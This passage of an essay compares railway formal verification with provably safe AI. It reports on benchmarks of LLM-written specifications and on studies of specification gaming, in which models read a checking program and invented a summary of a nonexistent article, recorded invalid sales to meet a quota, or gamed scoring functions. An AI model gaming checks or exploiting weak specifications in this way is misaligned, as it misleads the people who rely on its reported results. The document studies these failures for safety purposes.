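Even a specification that looks simple may need this scrutiny. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials:

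x gains access ⇒ x has presented valid credentials

A lock proven to open only for the correct password meets its specification even when it opens for a thief who stole the password or for someone who guessed a weak one. Proponents of provably safe AI themselves mention that, for 15 years, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

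## Can AI systems help to get the specification right?

Language models can write both programs and specifications. Given an instruction such as "sort these numbers", a model can produce a specification, which formally states what the program must do, then the program, and then a proof that the program satisfies the specification. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often the specification is right. On small programming exercises, the best systems of early 2026 nearly always wrote an acceptable specification, and they found mistakes in half of the human-written specifications for the same exercises. Models did far worse at describing whole systems, a task closer to what railway engineers need.

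### Too weak or too strong

Suppose that a model has to specify a sorting program and writes only that the output is in ascending order:

for all positions i < j: out(i) ≤ out(j)

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Adding conditions rules out more wrong programs. The table shows what each version still allows when the input is [3, 1, 3].

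| Specification | Output it allows | A program that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | [ ] | Always return an empty list |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] | Return as many zeros as there are numbers |
| Ascending order, same length, same set of values | [1, 1, 3] | List each value once, then fill up with copies of the smallest |
| Ascending order, each value as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] only | Sort the numbers |

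The last version adds this condition:

for every value v: count(v, out) = count(v, in)

There is only one way to arrange the input's numbers in ascending order, so every program that satisfies this version sorts correctly.

A specification can also be too strong. If it demands out(i) < out(j), no program can satisfy it for [3, 1, 3], because the two 3s are equal. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, define both kinds of mistake by comparing a model's specification M with a correct one, R. For every permitted input x and every output y:

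sound: M(x, y) ⇒ R(x, y)

complete: R(x, y) ⇒ M(x, y)

A sound specification allows only correct outputs, and a complete one allows all of them. For a sorting program, requiring only ascending order is complete but not sound, because it also allows lists with the wrong elements. Requiring each element to be strictly less than the next (<), with the right count of each, is sound but not complete, because it rules out correct outputs that contain repeated elements.

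### How to judge a specification

The strictest test of a model's specification is a proof that it is equivalent to a correct one. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) requires this proof for 161 exercises in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The researchers wrote a reference specification for each exercise and kept it hidden while the model wrote its own. This test can evaluate models, but engineers on a new project can't use it, because if they already had a correct specification, they would not need a model to write one.

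Tests need less preparation. For each exercise, Ye and colleagues supply some right outputs, which the specification must allow, and usually a larger number of wrong ones, which it must reject. One exercise is to remove the number at position 2, counting from 0, from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The right output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong ones are [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4], and each breaks a different clause of the reference. For sorting, the outputs [ ], [0, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 3] would expose the three weak versions in the table. But such a test catches a mistake only if someone has thought of a wrong output that reveals it.

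Engineers can also run a specification while experts watch, as the Düsseldorf team does with ProB. If the flawed toy railway gives train 1 and then train 2 permission to enter block 7, a signaller can object without reading the B specification. Watching a run can even expose a gap in the original requirements, provided that the run includes two trains approaching the junction.

A newer idea is to translate the specification back into ordinary language. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) describes a tool in which one model translates the specification without seeing the requirement, so it cannot simply repeat the requirement. A second model then judges whether the translation matches the requirement. For the weak sorting specification, the translation would be something like "no number in the output is smaller than the one before it". This leaves out where the numbers come from, so the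 second model has a good chance of noticing the difference. To measure how well such checks work, Amster and Baker collected 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four languages, each labelled as matching or not.

Back-translation compares a specification with the written requirement, so it finds faults in how the requirement was translated into the specification. It doesn't find what the requirement itself leaves out, such as the toy railway's missing rule about one holder per block, though a person who reads the back-translation might still notice the gap.

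### What the models achieved

In 2025, models were much better at writing specifications than at proving programs. Ye and colleagues gave them 189 exercises in Lean. With one attempt at each task, the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the exercises, a sound and complete specification for 52.3% and a successful proof for 4.9%. On CLEVER, another benchmark, a model had to get all the parts of an exercise right within ten minutes, and no system solved more than one exercise, adding two numbers.

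*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write the code and the proof for 12,504 finished specifications. It does not test whether they can write the specifications themselves. Results depended heavily on the language, and were best in Dafny, where an automatic prover handles much of the proof, and worst in Lean, where the model has to construct the proof itself.

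AI systems then quickly got better at proof. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated CLEVER with three systems that could use tools and correct their own work, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They solved up to 59 of the 161 exercises from start to finish. These systems had more time and better tools than those of 2025, so the gain is not due to the newer models alone.

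Each of these exercises concerns a single function. TLA+, like Event-B, is a notation for describing a whole system as a state and the steps that can change it. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat (2026) had AI models write such descriptions and used a model checker, a program that visits every state a description can reach, to test whether the descriptions had the required properties. The collection has 403 specifications that passed this check. The strongest AI model was right 16% of the time, or 26% if it was told the names that the checker expected.

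| Test | Size | Judge of the specification | Specifications right | Code and proof right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (Ye and colleagues) | 189 | Proof or tests against a reference | 52.3% | 4.9% (proof only) |
| CLEVER in 2025 (Thakur and colleagues) | 161 | Proved equivalence to a hidden reference | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| CLEVER in 2026 (Sosso and colleagues) | 161 | Proved equivalence to a hidden reference | 41.6% | 65.2% |
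| Vericoding (Bursuc and colleagues) | 12,504 | None, as the task supplies it | Not tested | Dafny 82%, Verus 44%, Lean 27% |
| TLA+-Bench (Bisharat) | 403 | Model checker | 16%, or 26% with names | Not tested |

(Each figure is the best that any one system achieved, except that the vericoding figures count a problem as solved if at least one of nine models solved it.)

Models may do better on exercises than on whole systems partly because the exercises are familiar. CLEVER's exercises come from HumanEval, which was published in 2021, so they were probably in the models' training data. The names also matter, since supplying them raised the TLA+ score by ten points. Even so, Bisharat found that the TLA+ each model wrote was readable by the tools far more often than it was correct, and that scores fell sharply on harder problems.

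*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports even lower scores for 25 models with freely available weights. Only 8.6% of the models' attempts passed the model checker with the best of four prompting methods. The other three methods scored zero, but missing modules and clashes between files caused those failures, so the zeros are weak evidence of how well the models understood the task.

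### Mistakes in the answer key

Thakur and colleagues took care over their reference specifications. The writers spent an average of 25 minutes on each, and another 15 reviewing one another's work. Yet Sosso and colleagues found 80 of the 161 arguably wrong. They sent all their findings to CLEVER's developers, who accepted every one.

Most of the mistakes, 48 of the 80, were slips in Lean. The commonest was to write "and" where the meaning required "if ... then". Suppose (the example is invented) that a program must return the largest number in a list, provided that the list is not empty. The right and the wrong specification look much alike:

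right: x is not empty ⇒ out is the largest number in x

wrong: x is not empty ∧ out is the largest number in x

The wrong version also has to hold for the empty list, but its first half is false for that list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it. Anyone who tries to write one will discover the mistake.

A specification that requires too little gives no such warning. The three systems wrote and proved programs for 34, 33 and 24 of the exercises with faulty references, and they succeeded more often when the fault made the reference weaker. Trying to prove a program exposed only about half of the faulty references. The systems found most of the others by comparing two specifications of the same exercise. Jaeger and Hardin had noted the same difference in B.

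Impossible specifications also spoiled CLEVER's own test. To show that specifications P and Q were equivalent, a model had to prove

for every program f: (for all x, P(f, x)) ⇔ (for all x, Q(f, x))

If no program can satisfy either P or Q, both are false for every program f, so the equivalence holds even if P is about the largest number and Q is about the smallest. Claude proved two equivalences that were empty in this way. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing P and Q for each input separately, or first proving that each can be satisfied by some program.

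The 41.6% in the table understates the models' performance because of the faulty references. In its better single run, Claude wrote specifications that reasonably interpreted the description for 157 of the 161 exercises, though only 56 were provably equivalent to the reference. Claude itself judged which were reasonable, and Sosso and colleagues then inspected its arguments.

Ambiguous descriptions caused some of the remaining gap. In thirteen exercises, the reference was sound but no system matched it, because the description allowed other readings, often about unusual inputs. When Claude was asked to list every admissible reading of the 105 exercises it had not yet matched, it produced 290 candidates, of which 15 were equivalent to the reference. A model can identify a sentence that has several meanings, but the people who need the program have to choose one.

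### Programs that exploit a weak specification

Thakur and colleagues give an example from FVAPPS, a larger benchmark whose specifications a language model wrote automatically. An election candidate can win a voter either by paying that person's price or by first winning a certain number of other voters, after which this one follows for free. The program has to find the lowest total cost of winning everyone. The formal specification required only four things:

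- The cost is at least 0.
- The cost is at most the sum of all the prices.
- If every voter needs 0 others, the cost is 0.
- For a single voter who needs 0 others and has a price of 5, the cost is 0.

All four are true of the right answer, but they are also true of a program that always returns 0. A test with two voters, each with a price of 5 and each willing to follow the other, would rule that program out, because the candidate has to pay one of them and the cost is therefore 5.

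Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their models' successes. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. When a specification was weak, models sometimes returned a trivial program, which Bursuc and colleagues regard as a correct solution to the task as stated. This is fair to the models, but someone who needed the intended program would still not have it.

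A model that cannot find a proof might also try to get around the checker by inserting a command to accept the result without proof, or by replacing the required property with "true". Bursuc and colleagues reject such commands and prevent the model from editing the specification. On inspection, they found no cheating that these checks had missed. Locking the specification prevents the model from weakening it, but doesn't fix a specification that was already weak. To address that problem, some of their tasks include tests, hidden from the model, that can be run on the finished program.

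If one model writes the specification, the code and the proof, a weaker specification makes the rest of its job easier. Ye and colleagues avoid this by requiring a proof against their own reference. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), with 400 problems, instead makes the model keep its first specification while it writes and repairs the code, and scores the adequacy of the specification separately from the validity of the code. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) likewise counts a result as successful only if the proof works and the specification matches the requirement. Either rule would deny credit for a proven program that always returned an empty list.

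### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians can face this problem too. They usually agree on what a theorem states, but someone has to write the statement in a formal language before a computer can check a proof of it, and AI now does much of that work. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), using AI to translate mathematics into Lean became practical in 2026.

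Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. It gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c, n: n ≥ 3 ⇒ aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean without requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed, but it would be false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) quotes the statement that Anthropic's AI system actually proved, which correctly includes the requirement. The mistake would have been harder to catch if someone had typed a < 0 instead of 0 < a. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement would be true and Lean would accept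 a very short proof.

An expert can check a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements are much longer. The classification of the finite simple groups sounds simple in words, but its formal statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the infinite families. The Xena post says that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and considered the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

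That makes sense for this theorem. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the list would probably lack a group, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. This reasoning fails for the sorting program, where leaving out a condition makes the proof easier. It would also fail here if a faulty definition were too broad.

Readers can also be wrong about which theorem a computer has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main statement in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper came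 with checked code could easily assume it did.

### Railway requirements

ter Beek and colleagues see a use for language models at the start of railway projects, when engineers have to extract requirements from standards, national rules and project documents. A model could turn rules for setting routes or locking switches into candidate formal properties. It could also explain why a proof had failed, or suggest invariants. The company Prover Technology is already combining AI with its tools for checking railway systems.

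Using an AI model to translate requirements is riskier than using it to suggest invariants. A false invariant makes the proof fail, so little is lost, but the proof may succeed with a mistranslated requirement, leaving the error in the specification. ter Beek and colleagues cite research in which AI models performed poorly in specialised fields, and they suggest giving the models access to the project's documents. They do not report success rates for railway work. The TLA+ results are a reason for caution, because B models of signalling systems are similar to TLA+ specifications.

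A model may be more useful for criticising specifications. Three AI systems found mistakes in 80 specifications that people had written and reviewed, and had to support their objections with arguments or counterexamples. For the toy railway, such a system might generate the question of whether two trains may hold the same block. A signalling engineer could answer at once, so a wrong or needless question would waste only a moment.

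ter Beek and colleagues warn that people tend to trust fluent output even when it contains errors. They want experts in railways and in formal methods to validate whatever a model produces, independently of the model, as RATP did with its suppliers' work. The supplier that signs the safety case remains responsible for the product.

### Do several models make an independent check?

A company might prefer to have one model check another instead of paying experts. The CLEVER audit gives some idea of how well this works. Its final list has 81 flawed exercises, the 80 with faulty references and one with a faulty auxiliary definition. Sosso and colleagues compiled the list from Claude's results. GPT-5.4 blamed the reference in 76 of these cases and Kimi in 62, so they missed 5 and 19. If their misses were independent, the number that both missed should be about

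81 · (5/81) · (19/81) ≈ 1.2

In fact they both missed 4. An overlap at least this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The numbers are small. Some mistakes are also harder to see than others, so human reviewers would probably miss some of the same ones too. But it would be wrong to multiply the models' error rates as if their checks were independent. Adding Kimi to GPT-5.4 exposed only one more flawed exercise.

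Models can also share a mistake with the specification they are checking. On five of the flawed exercises, at least one system's specification was provably equivalent to the faulty reference. Some repeated the error, some used the same faulty auxiliary definition, and some were equivalent only because no program could satisfy either specification. In one of these cases Claude reported no problem, and Sosso and colleagues found the fault by checking the results by hand.

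The main weakness of comparing AI systems' translations is that they all start from the same requirements document. If that document omits the rule that only one train can hold a block at a time, ten models can translate it faithfully and produce matching specifications, and the trains can still collide. Someone who knows how the railway runs, such as a signaller or a driver, has to confirm that the document contains everything that matters.

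Disagreement between models is more informative because it can show these people where to look, but it is not a complete guide. All three systems recognised that both readings were defensible in only 8 of the 13 ambiguous exercises, and GPT-5.4 in particular tended to call the other reading a mistake.

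## Which railway lessons carry over to AI goals, and which do not?

Supporters of provably safe AI can point to railways as a precedent. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a contributor to the proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues published, lists them among the fields where the approach has useful applications now or could have them soon. The argument from railways to AI has five premises:

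1. Proof keeps implementation errors out of a program. The evidence for this is good. Matra found no bugs in Météor's software after the proof, and CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no errors in the middle end.
2. The errors that remain lie in specifications, data, assumptions and unproven code. The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found mostly fit this. The railway evidence is thinner, because RATP never published a list of its 110 anomalies.
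3. People can find the dangerous specification errors before anyone gets hurt. RATP's 400 criticisms of Météor's specifications show that a good team finds many, but not what share it finds. At Toulouse, a false braking figure survived 13 years of regular tests.
4. Engineers can prove that an AI system meets its specification. They can do this for programs that AI writes and for some small neural networks. For the most advanced systems, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that existing techniques could not give strong assurances about behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to make proof practical for much more of the infrastructure around AI models, but a proof about the infrastructure is not a proof about the model.
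5. People can specify what they want from an AI system about as well as they can specify a safe railway. This depends on the system, and for the most ambitious ones it is probably false.

### Why railways were easy to specify

Signalling engineers had six advantages. The table shows whether each one also exists in three cases involving AI: a narrow controller, such as the one for the clinic's battery; ordinary software written by an AI; and a general agent that can use a computer, send messages and spend money, and that has been told to do what people want.

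| Advantage on railways | Narrow controller | AI-written software | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards are few, and people agree on them | Yes | Depends on the program's job | No |
| The track limits where a train can go | Yes, the controller has two actions | Yes, if the program can act only through fixed interfaces | No |
| Stopping is usually safe | Usually | Depends on the job | Only for what the agent has not yet done |
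| Safety is separate from function | Yes | Partly | No, the instruction concerns function |
| The system changes slowly | Fairly slowly | No, but tools can rerun the proof | No |
| The operator has its own validation team | Possible for a power grid, not for a clinic | Possible for large buyers | Hardly |

Everyone agrees that trains should not collide, so RATP could start from two feared events and break them down into 17 properties of an interlocking. There is no such list for a general agent working for the village clinic, because the nurse wants a full medicine cupboard, the manager wants to spend less and the patients want privacy. Each new thing the agent can do also adds ways to harm one of them.

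The hazards of AI-written software depend on what the software is used for. If a language model writes an interlocking program, RATP's 17 properties apply to it unchanged, because the proof is about the program, regardless of who wrote it. Almost all railway practice carries over to this case, including the need to check the properties themselves.

The track also made modelling easier. ClearSy's Octys models allow a train to speed up at almost any moment, and the proof still works because the train can go to so few places. A model of a general agent can't allow that much freedom. If the agent may write anything to anyone, some of its messages will do harm, and the safety property is false. A model that restricts what the agent may write relies on assumptions about how people react to what they read.

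Halting a general agent does not recall an email it has sent, reverse a payment it has made or stop a program it has started on another computer. The clinic's controller is more like a train, because stopping reduces the risk. If it stops selling power, the battery may still run down in fog, but more slowly.

ClearSy's proofs leave out functional properties such as punctuality. Doing what people want is also a functional property, because an agent that does nothing would fail at it without breaking any prohibition. Railway proofs are therefore weak evidence about an AI's goals. To prove that an agent does what people want, engineers would have to list, as assumptions, everything that affects what people want.

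Météor's software needed no modification for 18 years, but developers may replace an AI model within months. The specification for a general agent also goes out of date as people change their minds, sometimes because of what the agent has told them.

RATP was also an unusually capable customer. According to Valancogne's *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (2012), it built its own models of Météor's functions and, after the difficult experience with SACEM, joined SNCF in investing heavily to make B an industrial method. The users of a general agent have neither engineers like RATP's nor access to the AI model. Outside evaluators do some of the work a customer like RATP would do. For example, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the research group's tests of OpenAI's o3 before its release. But METR tests how a model behaves and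 doesn't write its specification.

### A metro does not search for gaps

In the toy railway, two trains could hold block 7 at once because nobody had forbidden it. This could cause a collision only when ordinary traffic brought two trains to the junction at about the same time, and the program did nothing to make that happen more often.

An optimising system compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score. If the highest-scoring plan it finds exploits a gap in the specification, the system will pick that plan, even without any aim to do harm.

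Some illustrative numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that one in a million of the plans that a specification permits is harmful. A system that chooses without regard to the gap picks a harmful plan about once in a million choices. At 20 choices a day, that is once in 137 years. Now suppose that another system examines n independent plans before each choice and prefers the harmful kind because it scores better. The chance that it finds at least one is

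1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

| Plans examined before each choice | Chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A system that examines a million plans has a 63% chance of doing harm with its first choice. If engineers close enough gaps to remove nine-tenths of the harmful plans, that chance falls to 9.5%, but the chance of at least one harmful choice in ten is 63%. To reduce the chance of harm to one in a billion per choice, they would have to leave no more than about one harmful plan in 10¹⁵.

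These figures assume that the plans are independent and that the system prefers the harmful ones. The plans a real system considers resemble one another, so a million of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. If harm makes no difference to the score, searching a million plans leaves the chance of choosing a harmful one at one in a million. If harm lowers the score, searching makes the system safer.

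Harmful plans can score higher than harmless ones when the score leaves out something people care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes what developers want, r\*, from the score they use in training, r̃. Early in training, outputs that score well on r̃ tend to score well on r\* too. Further optimisation can shift the model towards outputs that score higher on r̃ but lower on r\*. A weak system's good record is therefore poor evidence that a stronger system with the same specification will behave well.

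At Toulouse, the software treated a sliding train as stationary because its wheels had locked. The program was not rewarded for this error, but a controller trained to stop trains quickly could score well by locking the wheels if engineers measured the train's speed from their rotation.

Validators can search for gaps too. If they examined ten million independent plans, they would almost certainly find a harmful one, but they would also have to recognise it. A tool such as ProB finds states that violate a stated property, whereas a plan that exploits a gap violates none. If the validators had a formula for identifying such plans, they could add it to the specification. Without one, someone has to judge the plans, and nobody can read ten million of them. Another AI model could select the suspicious ones, but it might share the first model's mistakes.

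Another remedy is to give the system less choice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests proving that an AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it cannot hide anything in the answer. This works for sorting a list, but most tasks have many acceptable answers. For those, the post suggests limiting how much the AI can choose. If a rule outside the AI's control cut the million plans to 1,024 without regard to harm, the chance of a harmful choice would fall from 63% to 0.1%.

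### Models that exploited a badly stated objective

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised researchers. Some systems met the literal wording of an objective without doing the task. Others broke a constraint that developers had never stated, or had thought impossible to break. These are close to what railway engineers would call a specification error and a false assumption. The collection shows that such failures occur in many areas of AI, but not how often.

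Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often models exploit flaws in eight settings. In one, a model had to complete several tasks, each described in its own file, but one file was empty. The researchers told the model that a program would check the answers loosely:

checked: every task has an answer in the right format

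wanted: every answer responds to its task

In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an empty file, read the checking program and saw that it tested only the format. It then wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, on the last day of the quarter, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, such as those made by someone else.

Every leading model in the study exploited the flaws at least some of the time in most settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. This training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Telling a model not to exploit the flaw, or allowing it to give up, reduced the rate substantially but did not end the behaviour.

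The researchers designed the settings to make exploitation easy, and some are artificial, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. Newer models may also behave differently. But *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in leading models, which scored well on the visible reward and did worse on hidden safety objectives without training on the particular tasks.

A model may exploit a specification more often if it can read it. METR found that o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on a set of tasks called HCAST, but in about 30% of runs on another set, RE-Bench, including every run of one task. METR thinks the reason may be that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but adds that the tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model differed. If the first explanation is right, it raises a problem for proof, which needs an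 explicit specification. Writing the specification down helps reviewers find its gaps, but it can also help the AI system exploit them.

Proof can close some gaps. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes experiments with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for mathematical constructions while a program scores them. Some scoring programs tested at separate points whether a condition held everywhere, and the search exploited this. Suppose (the function is invented) that the system must find a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and that the program tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. This function passes:

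f(x) = (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4)

The function f(x) is zero or positive at every tested point but negative between 0.3 and 0.4. Anyone who tried to prove f(x) ≥ 0 for the whole range would discover this. People had stated the right condition but checked it incompletely, and proof removes that fault. In the empty-file task, the condition itself was wrong, and a proof that every answer had the right format would have succeeded anyway.

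### The dispute over formal verification

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to Dickson and to Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The railway record helps settle several of their disagreements.

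Dickson's basic objection is that a proof covers only a simplified model of the world. The guarantee for the computer on the Perseverance Mars lander, for instance, covered bugs in its software but not the landing. The reply is that a model can be vague as long as it is true. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can support a safety proof without predicting the temperature. A commenter on the reply calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models are both feasible and useful.

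The comment is false as a general claim. The system-level proof for Urbalis 400 works even though its model uses cautious bounds rather than exact predictions of how trains will move. But the braking figure at Toulouse was also meant to be cautious, and it was false on one wet slope. Calling a bound cautious makes an assumption, which someone has to check where the system will run.

A cautious model of people is much harder to build. Another reader of the same post asks how anyone would produce one for human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Railway proofs offer little help, because they assume that drivers see a red signal and brake in time, and don't cover how a driver would respond to a machine trying to persuade them. According to the post, the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individuals do, and should be used for power grids, supply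 chains and research processes instead. Railway experience supports limiting the approach to bounded domains, but that excludes general-purpose AI agents.

Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of 0% when engineers would offer an estimate. Martinez Suñe answers that a specification in Guaranteed Safe AI may include a probability of harm. Railway engineers likewise estimate how often each assumption fails. These estimates are useful because a relay fails at the same rate whether or not the software would benefit. A system that searches for gaps can make a rare situation common, so a failure rate measured in ordinary operation may be far too low.

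The disagreement is sharpest over Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to require safety proofs for DNA synthesis. Dickson does not expect such proofs, and Hatfield-Dodds says they would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply proposes a cautious rule that does not require simulating a human body. For a given virus, a computer would compare every viral protein with every protein on the surface of human cells. If none could help the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect people. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, and the wider screening system is beyond current abilities, according to the post.

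ClearSy looks for an accident in every scenario, and doing the same here shows another limit of the rule. A virus that destroys rice crops does not need to enter a human cell, so it could pass the test and still cause a famine. At best, the rule would show that a virus cannot infect people, not that it is harmless.

Another of Dickson's objections is that any guarantees about physical behaviour will cover only short periods. The reply describes an arrangement in which this would be enough. A powerful AI controls the system while a simpler controller stands by. Before each step, a checker confirms that the simpler controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. On-board train computers work in much the same way. For example, if a train runs at 20 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and has its speed checked every half second, it can safely continue at that speed until the next check if the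 distance to its limit is at least

20 · 0.5 + 20² / (2 · 1) = 210 m

The computer repeats the check, so it doesn't need to predict the rest of the journey. But repeating the check helps only if the fallback works. At Toulouse the fallback was the emergency brake, and the train slid with the brake on. It is unclear what a general agent's fallback would be once someone has acted on its message.

A system-level proof guarantees safety only while its assumptions are true, so operators still need monitoring to detect when those assumptions fail. That is why BEA-TT asked Siemens for a way to measure grip along the tracks. The comment that dismissed cautious models praises monitoring, but the railway record contradicts its claim that monitoring is "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

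Dickson also asks how users could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication and hardware that nobody has tampered with. These measures would solve only part of the problem. At La Milesse, they would have confirmed that the trackside computer was using the approved data, but that data contained the wrong speed limit.

Some later critics argue from mathematical logic. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that every sound verifier has limits that more computing power cannot remove, because a single case can contain more information than the verifier's formal system can describe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. Railway engineers never had to certify every safe program, because when they could not prove one,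 they rewrote it, even if it might have been safe. A gatekeeper with this kind of limit is too strict but not dangerous, though it might reject much of a general agent's useful work.

The two sides disagree less about ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified programs, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. According to the reply, secure software would be one of the main benefits of its approach.

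### What AI developers can copy from railways

The easiest practice to copy is ClearSy's book of assumptions, with an accident scenario for each entry. Suppose that the village clinic lets an AI agent order medicines, with instructions to keep the recorded stock high enough at the lowest cost. Part of its book might look like this:

| Assumption | Accident if it is false | Who can confirm it | Warning sign in operation |
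|---|---|---|---|
| The stock register matches the shelves | The agent orders nothing while the insulin runs out | The nurse who counts the stock | The count differs from the register |
| Products listed as equivalent are interchangeable | Children receive an adult dose | The pharmacist | Staff send a delivery back |
| Invoices come from the real suppliers | The clinic pays a fraudster | The bookkeeper | A supplier's account number changes |
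| The agent cannot edit the register | The agent raises the recorded stock instead of buying any | The engineer who sets its permissions | The stock rises without a delivery |

Editing the register would be the easiest way to follow the instructions as written. Railway engineers seldom need to worry about this sort of failure, because train-control software has no reason to make the rails slippery. For a system that searches for gaps, engineers should ask whether the system could make each assumption false and whether doing so would raise its score. If so, they need to block that route as well as confirm that the assumption is true today.

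Customers can also write their own safety properties, as RATP did for Météor. RATP's engineers read the specifications first, so they may have missed some of the same things Matra did. The clinic's pharmacist could avoid this by reading the developer's specification only after writing down what must never happen.

Experts also need to read what a system has actually proved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave an AI system 700 problems by Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. Of the 200 candidate solutions that the researchers could grade as right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 solved the problem Erdős intended. In many of the other 50, the system had misread a technical term because nobody had told it the database's conventions. In others, the written problem contained a mistake that made it too easy. Feng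 and colleagues note that formal verification cannot help with such errors, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes the same point about proof checkers.

Monitoring should test the assumptions in the conditions where the system operates. The operator at Toulouse tested its brakes regularly, but never on the slope where the train slid. At the clinic, the nurse has to count the stock on the shelves, because the agent might be able to change the register. The clinic also needs to decide in advance what happens if the count and the register differ. For instance, the agent could keep suggesting orders while a person places them, much as trains in Toulouse kept running during storms, but further apart.

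Finally, each claim of proof should state its scope. For the ordering agent, it might read:

- Proved: every order is for a product on the approved list and costs at most £500.
- Assumed: all orders pass through the checking program, and the approved list is right.
- Not covered: whether the clinic needs the product, what the agent writes to suppliers, and how many orders it places.

*Containment Verification* (2026) similarly says that proofs can cover an AI agent's actions but not whether the agent is truthful or manipulative.

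Listing what the proof does not cover can expose a gap. The agent could buy £5,000 worth of medicines in ten orders of £500, and each would pass. A bookkeeper who reads the list might ask for another rule:

total cost of the month's orders ≤ £2,000

Engineers can prove that the checking program enforces this. But they have no such formula for what the clinic needs, so the nurse still has to read the orders.
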